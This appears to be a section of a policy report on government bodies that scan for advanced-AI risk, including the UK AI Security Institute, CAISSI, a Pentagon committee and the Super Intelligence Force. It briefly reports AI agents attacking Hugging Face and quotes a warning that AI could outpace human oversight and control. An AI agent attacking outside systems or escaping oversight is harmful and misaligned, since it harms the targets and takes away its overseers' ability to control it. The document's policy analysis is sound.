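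Other parliamentary committees can press ministers about a particular event. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether the government still considered developers' voluntary commitments sufficient. A committee can make a minister explain a decision in public, but it usually has to wait for an incident before it knows what to ask.

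### Institutes that test models

The UK AI Security Institute can give ministers its own measurements, while most foresight offices must rely on what others have written. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

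The UK government first set up a temporary taskforce, which spent four months hiring a team. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced on 2 November 2023 that the taskforce would become a permanent institute and that the Prime Minister had committed to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade. The institute's remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, so it could study a danger before anyone had seen an example.

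The institute has since worked under three prime ministers from two parties. It has also outlasted its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer existed at the end of November 2026, although the institute's website still listed it as part of that department. This is good evidence that the institute can last, though its funding and position still depend on ministers.

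The UK's AI Security Institute has had unusually direct access to the head of government. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that have to respond to it.

The American institute began in the same month as the British one but has changed more since. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, including voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and tests of American and foreign models for national security risks. By October 2026 the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for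 Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing and support, CAISSI's budget of about $10 million would pay for 20 specialists. The British institute's budget is about eight times as large and would pay for 160. Twenty people could examine one important model carefully, but they would struggle if three companies released models in the same month.

The US government has also had trouble deciding who should run CAISSI. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to manage it jointly with his department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October, the news website The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could lead to quicker decisions on CAISSI's findings,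 but it could also leave a small testing team without its most experienced people.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 to plan for AI that does not exist yet. The requirement is in Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of buying equipment, research, intelligence and the budget.

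The law gives the committee six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or reaches AGI
- study which technologies could lead to AGI, and over what periods
- assess what adversaries might do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- analyse how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders
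- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, covering human override, money, staff and measurable goals
- develop ways to defend against an adversary's use of advanced AI

This is one of the clearest mandates any government has written on the subject, and the committee's members are themselves the decision-makers. If the budget chief agrees in a meeting that a network needs replacing, the money may follow fairly soon. But people this senior have little time to study AI, and Section 1535 does not give them a separate staff or budget, so the committee's work will probably be only as good as the papers their offices prepare.

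The committee must meet at least once every three months, so even if it began on the last permitted day, it should have met at least twice by the start of October 2026. There are no known press reports of a meeting, but the committee may still have met, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the meetings.

The better test will be the report on the committee's findings, which the deputy secretary must send to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified and he must make it public, though he may add a classified annex. If it is late or only restates the six tasks, Congress will have good reason to ask how often the members met. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due, so it has limited time to act on its findings.

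### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October 2026, is even more temporary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with help from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

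Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Its charter also covers how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and how it could respond better with its existing powers (Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal). These are sensible subjects for a first report because new powers would take much longer to obtain.

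The group's powers are unclear. Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the safety accord that six technology companies had signed the week before, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, has since told CNBC that the group is considering how officials could check companies' safety claims for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

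If the 120 days began with the announcement, the Force's report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon committee's. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, belongs to both groups, so he could tell each what the other has found. If the reports appear within a day of each other and give conflicting estimates of how soon AGI might arrive, that will suggest nobody compared them.

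| Body | Main job | Who receives its findings | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and studies their risks | Ministers, developers and the public | No end date |
| CAISSI | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | Commerce Department and White House | No end date |
| Section 1535 committee | Plans military policy for future AI | Pentagon leaders, Congress and the public | Until 31 December 2027 |
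| Super Intelligence Force | Recommends a federal role | President and his chief of staff | 120 days, unless extended or transferred |

### From a letter to a decision

The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister shows how quickly a warning can reach MPs and the public when it is sent directly to him. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the four-page letter, dated Sunday 29 November 2026. Andy Burnham read passages to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published the letter in full that afternoon.

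The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a Russian-language summary by Inc. Russia. AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research. At OpenAI's normal prices, the AI agents its researchers used in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

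The directors' argument holds even if AI does only part of the research. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors thought progress might speed up considerably as early as 2027. They also gave reasons it might not, such as a shortage of computing power or training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting unclear results.

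The directors wrote in the letter that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They were more definite about present safety techniques, seeing "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times).

A planner would find "highly uncertain" hard to use because it describes how little the directors trust their estimate without giving the estimate. One official could take it to mean a 5 per cent chance and another 50 per cent, and they might reasonably recommend different budgets. Even a wide range, such as 10 to 60 per cent over three years, would have been more useful.

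Burnham read out the directors' caveats to MPs. His office was less careful in its press notice, which describes a moment that the world "could be approaching" but quotes the Prime Minister as saying the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", the wording newspapers preferred.

That day Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked companies to be open about their research, offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute planned to draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risk.

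The letter probably did not cause all of this. Burnham could hardly have designed a Cabinet committee overnight, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. By early September, he had also given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. He told MPs that he had needed persuading to make that appointment and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

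More likely, the letter added evidence and urgency to a policy that was already taking shape. That is still useful, since ministers often need a reason to act now rather than next year. The new committee's decisions will be a better measure of the institute's influence. If the committee orders a department to replace its weakest computers by a certain date because of what the institute found, the warning will have led to a change that matters in an emergency.

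### Sharing the work between countries

Most countries cannot afford their own testing institute, so they depend partly on shared assessments. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and about 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate advisers. The report gives small governments a more careful summary of the evidence than their own officials could write.

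A yearly report is a poor source of urgent warnings, though. If its authors stop collecting evidence three months before publication and an official reads it six months after, the newest evidence is already nine months old. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow almost fivefold if it doubled every four months. Bengio and his colleagues have reduced this problem by publishing updates between editions.

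The EU's scientific panel can raise an alert at any time, which makes it more useful when time is short. But its alerts go to the European Commission, so a government outside the EU would learn of the danger only if someone passed the alert on.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year without recommending particular policies. Because it belongs to the UN, it can reach governments that have no AI industry and little influence in Washington or Brussels. Its remit excludes military AI, so it cannot help a defence ministry much with some of the most serious risks.

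These bodies are good at establishing what most experts accept, but less good at judging a new and disputed result from a single company, which may be what a government most needs to know. A country with even three or four technical specialists can get more from these bodies, because those specialists can work out what the evidence means for its hospitals and power stations.

### Disputes over design

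People who design horizon-scanning units disagree about whether to put them at the centre of government or in a department. A central unit can reach the head of government quickly and see when one AI model threatens several services at once. A department knows its own equipment, whereas staff in the Prime Minister's office are unlikely to know which hospitals still use an old ventilator system or how long it would take to replace. The easiest answer is to test models centrally and name one person in each department who must read the results and reply.

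It is harder to decide how close the unit should be to ministers. Advisers who work closely with ministers learn which decisions are coming and can time their warnings accordingly, but they may also learn which findings are unwelcome. The British institute has kept some distance in its regular publications. For example, its Frontier AI Trends Report was not intended to recommend policy, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This protects the scientists from political arguments, but somebody else then has to turn a test result into advice for a hospital. Ministers can reasonably decide when they need a finding and what to do about it, as long as they cannot change the finding.

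Secrecy protects companies and keeps useful details from criminals, but outsiders can check a public warning, and a minister cannot easily deny receiving it. The Pentagon committee's arrangement, a public report with an optional secret annex, is sensible. Still, publishing a warning can make it less frank. If the British directors expect the Prime Minister to read their next letter aloud within a day, they may write it for newspapers as well as for him, and leave out a blunt sentence that he needed to see.

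The staff of a unit that studies only AI may exaggerate the danger because their jobs depend on AI being seen as a threat. A general unit can compare AI with pandemics and floods, and can notice combinations of risks, such as a cyberattack during a heatwave. But without specialists it may not be able to tell a real advance from a company's advertising. Testing a frontier model takes so much skill that a government probably needs a specialist team, whose findings then go into the same national risk assessment as other threats.

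### Does foresight change policy?

There is little evidence that foresight units improve decisions. In 2021 the School of International Futures, a non-profit, compared foresight systems in eight countries for the UK Government Office for Science. The study is a helpful guide to how governments organise foresight, but it mostly describes what experienced practitioners believe makes a system effective. Nobody can observe the same government without its foresight office, and people who work in foresight have an interest in finding that it helps.

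A good unit can also look useless because it rarely succeeds. Suppose a unit costs £4 million a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of changing a decision in a way that saves £200 million. On average it saves £20 million a year, five times its cost. But it has a 59 per cent chance of having saved nothing after five years, and a 35 per cent chance after ten. A finance ministry that judged it by results over one parliament would probably close it.

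Governments could get better evidence of horizon scanning's influence by testing it directly. The British government could send a new AI briefing to 19 of England's 38 local resilience forums, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. If 12 forums in the first group and only 4 in the second changed their emergency plans during those six months, the briefing almost certainly made a difference. The experiment would show whether forums had used the briefing, but not whether their changes were wise.

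### How units fail

The most common failure is that officials publish a thoughtful report that nobody asked for and nobody has to answer. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a group produces anything. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a consortium on AI safety that grew to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, though it may have done good work in private. In 2026 NIST gave the consortium a new name and six working groups.

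Reliance on developers is harder to avoid. The British institute does its own tests, but much of the data in its November letter came from the companies' internal estimates. It also needs their permission to test unreleased models. People also move between government and industry. The Commons committee chair who wrote about the Hugging Face attack was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who chairs a public research agency, had accepted a global lobbying role. Governments would have few experts left if they refused to hire anyone with industry experience, so they need firm rules on what officials must declare and how soon they can move.

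An expiry date can keep a temporary group from continuing after it is no longer needed, but it does harm when the danger outlasts the group. The Super Intelligence Force may recommend an incident-reporting system that takes two years to build, although its charter lasts 120 days. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that someone could extend the work or transfer it to another body. Unless the group's report names who will take over, there may be no one responsible for its recommendations by the spring.

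A new name is weaker evidence of trouble. *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with a new logo and web address. The office was following Trump's order to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and its work may not have changed. The American testing institute's change of name in 2025 mattered more because its stated mission also shifted towards competitiveness and foreign threats. Outsiders should mainly compare an office's staff, budget and tasks before and after a change of name.

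Leaders can close a unit when they dislike what it writes. The Strategic Futures Group looked further ahead than any other part of the US intelligence community, and it published a report called *Global Trends* every four years. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the group. Her office accused it of breaking professional standards in a draft of the next report to promote a political agenda. That edition never came out, so outsiders cannot judge whether the accusation was fair. A year later her successor, Clayton, had 120 days to lead a new study of AI's future without the group's help.

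The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had seemed even safer. It had compared America's long-term military strengths with those of its rivals since 1973, and Andrew Marshall led it from then until 2015. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities. A rebuilt office can use the old name and files, but its analysts will know what happened to their predecessors, which may make them more careful about telling a secretary something he doesn't want to hear.

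### Questions for judging a unit

An outsider can learn a good deal about a scanning unit by asking its head these questions:

- Which decision did your work change in the past year, and who made it?
- Who has to reply to your warnings, and by what date?
- How many of your staff could test a new AI model this week?
- What would you still know if the largest developer stopped talking to you?
- When did you last tell a minister something unwelcome, and what happened next?
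- Which of your past warnings turned out to be wrong?
- What happens to your budget and your unfinished work if the minister leaves tomorrow?
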